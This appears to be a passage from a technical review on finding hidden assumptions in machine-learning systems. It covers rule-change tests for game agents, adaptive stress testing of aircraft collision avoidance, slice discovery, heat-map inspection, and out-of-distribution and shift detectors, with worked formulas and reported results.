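*PokerOWL* (2026), from the same institute as GNOME, tested single changes and pairs of changes to a version of Texas Hold'em poker. It has 25 single changes, five in each of five categories. Only changes from different categories can be combined, which gives 250 possible pairs. About half of the single changes hurt the performance of an agent that had learned the ordinary game by trial and error.

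The researchers could not infer the effect of two changes together from tests of each change alone. When they added cautious players to a table of rule-based opponents, the agent's average final cash ranged from about 96 to 775, depending on the second change. Some pairs of changes helped the agent. One change rewards players for staying in with low cards, and another puts more low cards in the deck, so an agent could profit from the combination without adapting.

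The effect of a single change also depended on the opponents. A ban on folding (giving up a hand) cut the agent's cash to half against players who acted at random and to a third against the rule-based ones. Against players who never fold or raise, its cash rose by 20 per cent. An agent that could switch to a second network trained under the ban did only slightly better than the original against the random and rule-based players. So most of the loss apparently came from the changed game, where skilled players can no longer abandon bad hands, rather than from a hidden assumption that folding is allowed.

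Developers can test every pair of changes with fewer versions of the game by switching on several changes at once. For 12 changes, seven carefully chosen versions are enough to include, for every pair, a version with both changes, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. If the system fails on one of these versions, developers need further tests to identify which changes are responsible. A beneficial change can also hide the effect of a harmful one in the same version.

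### Testers change only what they can think of

The main objection to this approach is that an assumption stays hidden because nobody has thought of it, so nobody will put it on the list. CoinRun's designers overlooked the coin's position, and researchers built the lazy-opponent test for Pong only after they had found the shortcut by other means.

Using separate teams partly answers this objection. Testers who did not build the agent are less likely to share its builders' blind spots, and the builders cannot tailor the agent to the test. But both groups know ordinary Monopoly and may make the same assumptions about it. The software also limits what testers can change. *PokerOWL* excludes any change to the format of an agent's inputs or its list of possible actions, because such a change could crash the agent. The test would therefore never include a poker equivalent of the longer knight jump.

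Generated changes depend less on what a tester imagines, but the generator can only alter what the model contains. A model of wildlife photographs that listed species and poses but not backgrounds would never produce a familiar animal in front of unfamiliar rocks. The model can also be wrong. The developers in Bercasio and colleagues' work modelled Monopoly with an extra turn for rolling doubles. Some of the generated changes therefore concerned a rule that their simulator did not have.

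Letting a developer choose which changes to test brings back some of the bias that the generator was meant to remove. A developer who picks one promising change out of 100 may discard the one that would have exposed a real weakness. Testing all 100 would be better, but someone still has to program each change into the game by hand. Bercasio and colleagues hope to remove that work by building a simulator that runs the abstract model directly.

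Any collection of changes also becomes less useful once developers have seen it. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically release some of their hidden changes to help the teams improve, then test on the rest. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that tests need a continual supply of new games with different underlying rules, not just new settings for a familiar game. Developers would find it harder to prepare for such tests, but a wholly new game measures how well a system learns and cannot reveal what the system assumes about chess or city traffic.

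Some weaknesses, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings, appear without any change to the game. SAIL-ON's list includes opponents with new strategies, but a tester working from it would still have had to find the ring attack.

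## What can automated search and inspection of a model add?

Developers can look for assumptions that nobody thought to list by having a program search a simulator for events that make the system fail, or by examining the trained model and its mistakes for signs of what it relies on. A successful search produces an actual failure, though the cause may be unclear. Inspection suggests a cause that someone still has to test.

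### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any system will fail in a simulator if the events are strange enough. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into a self-driving car's lane too late for any software to avoid a collision. Their method therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

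The method needs a simulator and a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another vehicle. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances, and the system under test responds as it normally would. The agent's total reward is

Σ log p(x | s) + R if the system fails, or Σ log p(x | s) − d if it doesn't

where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s, R is a large bonus, and d measures how far the system was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest reward is also the most likely one. The distance d lets the agent learn from near misses before it has found any failure.

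Suppose R is 100. A failure that requires three events, each with a probability of 0.1, scores 100 + 3 × log 0.1, or about 93.1. A failure that requires one event with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 90.8. A sequence that misses by 20 metres scores at most −20.

The agent does not need access to the system's code or internal state. It chooses the seeds for the random-number generator that produces every random event in the simulator. The same seeds always produce the same events, so the agent can return to a promising moment and try another continuation, and developers can replay any failure it finds.

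### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used an automated search to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures for 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three.

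The search started from situations that were likely to lead to a near-collision without intervention, then looked for pilot manoeuvres that would cause one, so these percentages are not failure rates. In much larger sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had a 17 to 54 per cent lower risk of near-collision than TCAS, the system it was due to replace.

Some of the failures point to an assumption in ACAS X that at least one aircraft will be free to manoeuvre. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above or below it. In several of the three-aircraft failures, all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. ACAS X's developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without being directed towards it.

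In another failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its first instructions but before the pilots reacted. One pilot then followed an instruction to climb, although that aircraft was now below the other. The instruction would have been safe only if the aircraft had kept their vertical order during the pilot's five-second delay.

A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for events that make only one of them fail. It returned 27,000 sequences from 2,700 starting situations, including 28 in which only ACAS X failed. When Lee and colleagues reversed the roles, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. A developer could use the same approach to compare software before and after an update. It might have caught the Waymo update that made cars drive past stopped school buses, if the simulator included such buses.

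The search cannot find failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out. In this study, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not show what happens when a sensor is wrong or a pilot ignores an instruction. The probabilities also depend on the model. Lee and colleagues believe that sudden dives towards another aircraft are rarer than their model implies, because it omits the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic. The most likely single sequence also may not be an example of the most common kind of failure, whose probability may be spread over many slightly different sequences.

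*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Deep reinforcement learning found higher-probability failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. The paper leaves more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to later work. A simulator with a simple pedestrian model could easily omit the pedestrian behaviour that the software handles badly.

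### Training an opponent against a frozen system

A similar search produced the attackers that beat KataGo, but it rewarded them for winning, however unusual their moves were. That makes sense when a real opponent would also choose whatever works, but unlike adaptive stress testing, it does not account for how likely the failure is.

Adaptive stress testing returns a sequence of events from one starting situation, while the trained KataGo attacker learned a strategy that worked in game after game and that people could copy. Training against a frozen system gives the attacker a fixed target, but the attacker may then exploit quirks specific to that copy.

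### Why an empty search is weak evidence of safety

Lee and colleagues also ran random simulation on the same kind of two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time as their adaptive search. Random simulation found no near-collisions, so a developer who used it alone would have seen no failures. The adaptive search found more near-collisions the longer it ran.

The value of an empty search depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. Call that probability q, and let r be the probability, before the search, that a failure exists. After an empty search, the probability becomes

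r(1 − q) / (1 − rq)

If r is 50 per cent and q is 20 per cent, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 per cent, but if q is 95 per cent, it lowers it to about 5 per cent. Usually nobody knows q. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when their search returns no near-collision, either none was possible or the search missed one. Likewise, some of the attackers trained against KataGo seem to have failed only because they got stuck.

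The earlier calculation for 300 random runs without a failure does not apply to a directed search, which does not sample situations at the rate they occur in use. Exhaustive mathematical methods can prove that a model of a system has no failures, but they scale poorly to large systems. Their users often have to simplify the system first, which introduces new assumptions.

Developers can estimate q by planting faults and counting how many the search finds. Researchers have done something similar for methods that look for patterns in a model's mistakes.

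### Grouping a model's mistakes

Some networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. Such a network makes many of its mistakes on patients without drains, including those who haven't been treated yet. If nobody has recorded which patients have drains, researchers can't detect this pattern from the network's average score.

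Slice discovery looks for such groups, or slices, automatically. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method. The first step turns each example into a vector, or list of numbers, using a network such as CLIP that gives similar vectors to pictures and phrases with similar meanings.

The second step groups examples that look alike and on which the model behaves alike. An example fits slice j well if

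P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

is large, where z is its vector, y the right answer and ŷ the model's answer. With γ = 0, Domino would group pictures only by their content. A larger γ favours groups with the same kind of mistake, such as pictures without a bird in which the model reports one.

In the third step, Domino finds a phrase for each slice. It averages the slice's vectors, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for "bird" and the second for "sky". Pictures without birds average (0, 0.2), while the slice of false alarms averages (0, 0.9). The difference is (0, 0.7), which matches "sky" and not "bird".

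To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one slice on which the model was known to do badly. Domino found the slice in 36 per cent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase named the slice correctly in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of slice, and the right name was among its top ten in 49 to 57 per cent.

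Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, even though every case contained one. For slices caused by a correlation between the answer and another feature, which are the closest to shortcuts, Domino's grouping step did worse than a crude method that sorted examples only by the right answer and the model's answer. A likely reason is that a shortcut's errors already fall mostly into one of those categories, such as examples with no bird where the model predicts one.

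Slice discovery also relies on the model's mistakes, so it can find a shortcut only if that shortcut sometimes fails in the available examples. In the two-cue example, the shortcut always agreed with the right answer, so a model that relied entirely on it would make no errors on similar data. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

### A classifier that recognised horses by a label

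Heat maps can reveal a cue even when the model's answers are right. They colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for a class and works back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

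R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, two classifiers recognised horses almost equally well. A neural network scored 81.6 out of 100, and an older type of classifier that summarises small patches of the image statistically scored 80.5. The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner of the image.

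That corner contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Almost nobody looks through all 9,963 images in the collection, and the tag had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. The test pictures came from the same collection, so using the tag raised the model's test score.

Heat maps also helped researchers find a strange strategy in the Atari game Pinball. The agent's maps stopped highlighting the flippers, which a player normally uses to hit the ball. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch. This strategy works only because the game allows endless nudges, whereas a real pinball machine would soon end the player's turn.

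### Grouping the heat maps

A person can't study thousands of heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method for grouping them. It shrinks the maps to the same size, measures how similar they are, and groups them using spectral clustering. The number of groups is estimated from a list of values calculated from the similarities and ordered from smallest to largest. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, four of these values would be zero. In practice, the number of values before the first large jump suggests how many groups there are.

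SpRAy found four groups of maps for the older classifier's horse pictures. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads other pictures by repeating the pixels at their borders. Photographs of aeroplanes usually have plain sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the blue strips this padding produced to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. A tester who listed only what photographs show would probably have missed it too, because the cue came from the padding.

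Even grouped heat maps don't show how the model uses a cue, which is the limitation that misled observers in Pong. If a map highlights the whole body of the cat with elephant skin, the network could be using its outline or its skin. Heat maps also can't pinpoint a cue spread over the entire picture, such as a slight colour tint.

A developer could also form different theories about the same network depending on which inspection technique they used, because the techniques measure different things. In the Atari game Breakout, skilled agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel, but a common alternative, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed, did not.

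### Agents whose rules a person can read

Concept-bottleneck agents avoid some of this ambiguity because they make every decision from named quantities. In the design by Delfosse and colleagues, one part lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and a second calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the developers then convert it into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree turns the skier right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

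The tree plays the game, so anyone who reads it sees the actual rule. The researchers discovered the Pong shortcut this way. A person can also remove an item from the list and retrain the agent, as the researchers did with Pong's opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues report that their agents did at least as well as pixel-based ones on all nine Atari games they tried, but their results table doesn't fully support this. In Boxing, pixel-based agents scored 90.3. Agents that used the full list of concepts scored 97.1, but the score fell to 69.0 after the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant. These included each boxer's previous position, which may have helped the agent judge movement. A person who edits the list can therefore make a wrong assumption of their own.

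The same thing can happen when a person edits the rewards. To teach the agent to ski between pairs of flags, the researchers added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there, so they added another reward for speed.

The method also depends on a complete list of objects and relations. The researchers took almost perfect information about objects from the game's memory. When they simulated a less accurate detector, a version of the method that used a neural network instead of a tree still learned well in every game except Kangaroo. Mazes such as those in Ms. Pac-Man need concepts that the list does not yet include. This problem would be much harder for a self-driving car, since it can't read the objects on a real street from a computer's memory.

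### Testing an explanation

Different hypotheses about why a model behaves as it does can fit the same evidence, as they did with the Pong heat maps. To distinguish between them, developers have to change something and see how the model responds.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' experiment on the horse classifier is an example of a good test. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a sports car changed the output from "car" to "horse". The first edit shows that the classifier needed the tag to recognise the horse in that picture, and the second shows that the tag could make it output "horse" when no horse was present.

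They also gave the edited horse picture to the neural network, and its output hardly changed. This suggests that the edit had not damaged the picture in some other way, since a confusing smudge where the tag had been might have made the neural network fail too. When the researchers tested the aeroplane shortcut by changing how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

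Developers still need this kind of test before they apply a readable rule to another system. The Pong rule came from a concept-bottleneck agent, and it was only a guess about pixel-based agents until tests on altered games confirmed it.

### Using a language model to guess the cue

Language models can automatically propose spurious cues that a model might rely on. *SpurLens* (2025) uses GPT-4 to list objects and backgrounds that often appear in pictures of a given class. It then filters the list with four questions, including whether the item can exist without the class object and whether it is part of that object, to keep things that often accompany the object but do not define it.

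One of these filters could discard an important cue. *SpurLens* drops a feature if GPT-4 answers that all or almost all members of the class have it, and it might well give that answer for boats and water. Yet the older classifier in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study recognised boats mainly by water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. A language model given only a class name is also unlikely to suggest a source tag on pictures of horses, because the link exists only in that collection.

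*UNMASK* (2026) addresses this second problem for systems that classify text. It gives a language model batches of the training examples, without their labels, and asks for surface patterns that recur but that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, the model writes a short true-or-false test that a program can run on any text, such as whether it contains a question mark. A second language model then edits texts to check whether a suspected pattern affects the classifier's answer.

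The same check can work for pictures if an image generator adds or removes the suspected cue and leaves everything else alone, which is difficult to guarantee. A generator that replaces the water behind a boat may also change the hull or the lighting, and the classifier may react to those changes. As a control, developers can have the generator redraw the picture but keep the water, then compare the classifier's output on the two versions.

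A language model can propose many cues, so developers should retest any that seem confirmed to rule out false alarms. The share of proposed cues that survive retesting shows how good the guesses are, but developers can learn how many real cues the method misses only by planting shortcuts and checking how many it finds.

The methods have different requirements and blind spots, so a developer who can afford several will learn more than from repeating one:

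| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can find | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator with controllable random events | Thousands of simulated runs per starting situation | Plausible events that the system can't handle | Anything missing from the simulator |
| Trained opponent | A frozen copy to play against | Heavy computing; about 14% of KataGo's own for the ring attacker | Assumptions about how opponents behave | Weaknesses the attacker never discovers |
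| Slice discovery | The model's answers and labelled examples | Little, if a suitable network for making vectors exists | Cues that sometimes fail in the data | Cues that never fail in the data |
| Cues proposed by a language model | Class names or training examples, and the model's answers to edited inputs | Editing and retesting many examples | Cues that words can describe | Cues the language model doesn't suggest |
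| Grouped heat maps | The model's internal calculations | A person's time to interpret the groups | Cues in a particular part of the picture | How the model uses the cue |
| Concept-bottleneck agents | Control over how the agent is built | An object detector, a list of relations and new training | Reliance on a named object or relation | Anything not on the list |

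## Can a system notice that one of its assumptions has broken?

Testing before deployment will miss some hidden assumptions, so developers can also add a detector that raises an alarm when one breaks in use. The detector can score how unfamiliar each input is, compare a batch of recent inputs with older ones, or compare an agent's predictions with what happened. Detectors also rely on assumptions, so they need testing too.

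### Scoring one input at a time

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Most methods calculate a score from a trained classifier and flag the input when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest method flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low, but networks can assign a very high probability to a class even when the input is unlike anything in their training data.

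Another common score uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before choosing an answer. It measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest class. If the features vary independently, this Mahalanobis distance d is given by

d² = Σ (x_i − μ_i)² / σ_i²

where x_i is the input's value for feature i, μ_i is the class average and σ_i is the standard deviation in training. A difference of 10 adds 100 to d² if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if it is 10.

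Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither score measures what it is supposed to. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. A random dog picture scored as more unfamiliar than a random picture from the trained classes 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), compared with 50% for guessing. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

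Confidence scores do not reliably distinguish unfamiliar pictures from difficult ones. A classifier may reasonably have low confidence in its label for a familiar kind of photograph if it contains objects from two ImageNet classes. In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

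Larger networks with more varied training do better, but progress is slow. Li and colleagues took features from a very large version of DINOv2 and trained a classifier on examples of both ImageNet pictures and similar pictures from other classes. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score. They call this error irreducible, but their classifier could only draw a straight boundary between the two sets, so a more flexible one might reduce it.

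A detector can also miss things that look out of place to a person. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. One network had learned to classify reddish-brown skin lesions from photographs without ink marks. Mahalanobis distance, one of the methods, had a 31.5 per cent higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though black looks less like a lesion. Most methods did significantly worse when the unfamiliar object differed in colour from the region the network had learned to use.

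The distance formula may explain this. Dividing by a large σ² discounts differences in directions that already varied a lot in training, and changes in the ink's colour moved the features mainly in those directions. Removing them reduced the problem for several methods. A developer who had tested the detector only on red ink would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

The test data can be faulty as well. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's "unfamiliar" pictures included a class the network had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

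### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is shifted, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are shifted, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or about 2 per cent, are shifted.

On a test set with equal numbers of normal and shifted inputs, 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC does not reveal the problem either, because it does not depend on how common shifted inputs are. Developers therefore need to estimate how often shifts occur after deployment and measure false alarms on a long run of normal data. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

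Waiting for several alarms can help when a shift lasts, as fog does. If mistakes on successive images were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, and still catch 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of shifts. However, neighbouring video frames look alike, so a detector that is wrong about one tends to be wrong about the next, and the real benefit would be smaller.

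### Testing whether a batch has shifted

A single bright photograph may be normal, but a thousand in a row suggest that something has changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect such changes in images of handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10 photographs. The best method overall compared a classifier's output probabilities on old and new images.

For each class, the method calculates what share of the images received a probability of at most z. It does this for both batches and finds the largest gap between the two curves:

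Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

A statistical test then estimates how likely so large a gap would be if nothing had changed. With ten classes there are ten chances of a false alarm, so the method requires a result below 0.05/10 = 0.005 for at least one class. The table shows how often it detected simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotated pictures or a missing class:

| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
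|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Only 10% of images affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

A sudden change to every image is much easier to detect than a rare problem. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm could raise about 18 a year even if the data never shifted.

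Some real shifts are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their detection method found the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The method also found a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

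To find out whether a shift matters, researchers trained a second network to tell old images from new ones. A person would then label the images this network was most certain were new, and the developers would check the original classifier's answers against those labels. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the full batch.

A batch test on a classifier's outputs can still miss a complete failure. In the two-cue example, suppose a system relies entirely on the shortcut, and half the right answers are +1 and half are −1. Flipping the shortcut makes every answer wrong, but the outputs are still split evenly, so the test finds no difference. Testing each cue separately would miss the change too, because each cue is also still split evenly. The test would have to check how the two cues occur together. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts can disappear when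 a method reduces images to a few numbers. They suspect that this is very rare unless somebody causes it deliberately, but the loss of a shortcut could be an exception.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

An agent that has learned a model of the game can also check whether the game still matches it. A model of ordinary Pong would predict that the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so a paddle that stayed still should soon produce a clear prediction error. Many agents have no such model because they learn only which action to take.

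Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, gave a Monopoly agent two graphs. One records facts, such as the price of a property, and the other records rules as conditions and effects, such as how a roll of five moves a player from one space to another. The agent updates the graphs as it plays and raises an alarm when a supposedly fixed fact or rule changes. Changes to dice or card decks take longer to notice because the agent must collect enough results to distinguish a new distribution from luck. For example, if a die lands on six 25 per cent of the time instead of 16.7 per cent, a standard test needs about 170 rolls to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

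An independent team tested the agent on changes that its builders had not seen. The agent detected 73.8 per cent of them, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. The undetected changes did not always lower its win rate, so some may not have required a different strategy.

In the SAIL-ON evaluations, agents had to signal when they were confident that the game had changed. *NovPhy* describes two of the programme's measures, the percentage of trials in which the agent signalled only after the change began and the average number of tasks it needed to notice the change. An agent fails the whole trial if it gives a false alarm before the change. If it has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each game and the change comes after 50 normal games, it has only a 61 per cent chance (0.99^50) of reaching the change without one.

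Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report this measure for their own Monopoly agent. In each pair of figures, the first is the percentage of trials in which their agent correctly detected the change, and the second is the best competitor's:

| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, such as rents | 90 / 80 | 90 / 90 | 75 / 20 |
| Layout, such as the order of properties | 52 / 3 | 32 / 13 | 32 / 20 |
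| New kinds of object or action | 40 / 20 | 47 / 20 | 48 / 24 |

The figures fit Holder and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can cope with a change without reliably detecting it. This agent still won most of its games after the hard layout changes, which it seldom detected correctly. It detected hard changes to objects or actions more often, but won fewer than a third of the games that followed. The figures do not separate missed changes from early false alarms.

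### When the picture looks ordinary but the rule has changed

In Angry Birds, players launch birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltered by wood, ice and stone. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2023) changed the game's physics without changing how anything looked. In some levels pigs fell more slowly, in others wood was bouncier, and in others stone was harder to destroy. No detector could find these changes from a level's opening picture, because the picture was identical to that of an ordinary level.

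The player has to do something that reveals the change. If a block has less friction, making it slide may expose this, but dropping it may not. Pinto and colleagues therefore calculated how hard a change was to detect in each level, partly from the share of reachable targets that would reveal nothing:

M = (N − n) / N

Here N is the number of objects a bird can hit directly, and n is the number of those that, when hit, would make a changed object move in a way that reveals the change. If n is two and N is five, M is 0.6. The full measure also depends on how many well-chosen shots a player would need.

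Twenty people practised on ordinary levels and then looked for changes in 15 new ones. Everyone noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, but nobody did in the hard levels. People detected each of the three changes least often in the levels the calculation rated as hard. The participants knew they were looking for a change, so a player who was only trying to win might miss even more. A low detection score can therefore mean that the agent never had a chance to observe the change, and a fair test has to check for this.

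### When a strange picture causes no trouble

An unfamiliar input is only a problem if the system handles it badly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging detectors by whether they catch the model's mistakes. One of the paper's networks still classified 80.4 per cent of brightened CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 93.7 per cent of ordinary ones.

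Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliarity checks 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 brightened ones, and rejects every brightened one. It rejects 196 wrong answers but also 804 right ones, and accepts 63 wrong answers on the ordinary pictures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures the rejected mistakes as safety gain, the accepted mistakes as residual hazard, and the rejected right answers as availability cost. A developer can measure all three on labelled test images before deployment.

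Guérin and colleagues also simulated perfect detectors of unfamiliarity on 27 sets of altered or unfamiliar pictures, with two networks for each set. Even when the unfamiliar pictures belonged to new classes, so the network got all of them wrong, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's mistakes. It missed more when the pictures had changed in brightness or sharpness. The real detector that was best at finding unfamiliar pictures was not always the best at finding mistakes.

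*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, a 2026 paper, supports this distinction by citing studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures. Making a classifier less confident on unfamiliar pictures can also cause failures. When Li and colleagues trained a network to assign equal probability to every class on unrelated images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes fell by more than 10 per cent.

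*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal features. The system discards a prediction if the features the model relies on to locate a runway are missing, even if the picture looks normal and the output is confident. This could catch some failures that a test of the picture would miss. But if the model relies on a shortcut, the shortcut's features may be present when the prediction is wrong, and the check would accept that prediction.

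### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how often alarms are correct and how bad a needless response is. In the base-rate example, about 53 alarms are false for every correct one. If responding always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile only when the harm would be more than about 53 times as bad as a needless response. Taking another sensor reading could easily meet that standard, but braking hard on a busy road might not. That concern had led Uber to delay its cars' braking.

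A system can discard a suspect answer only if it has something to use instead. An aircraft that rejects its camera's estimate of the runway's position needs another source or a pilot who is ready to take over. A human fallback works poorly if the person has stopped paying attention, as in Tempe. Detecting a problem also helps little if the planned response is too weak, as with the Waymo car on the flooded road.

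When an alarm flags a batch of images, a classifier's developers can label a small sample before deciding whether to retrain. An agent may be able to adapt during use. Peng and colleagues changed the prices or rents of some Monopoly properties, which cut their agent's win rate from about 48 to 25 per cent. Retraining on the changed game restored it to about 50 per cent, and the agent with a graph of the game recovered faster than one without. They also designed the agent to practise on simulated games between moves, using its updated rules, but their retraining experiment did not test this. The graph's predictions still contained errors, so an agent that practised this way could learn to play well by the wrong rules.
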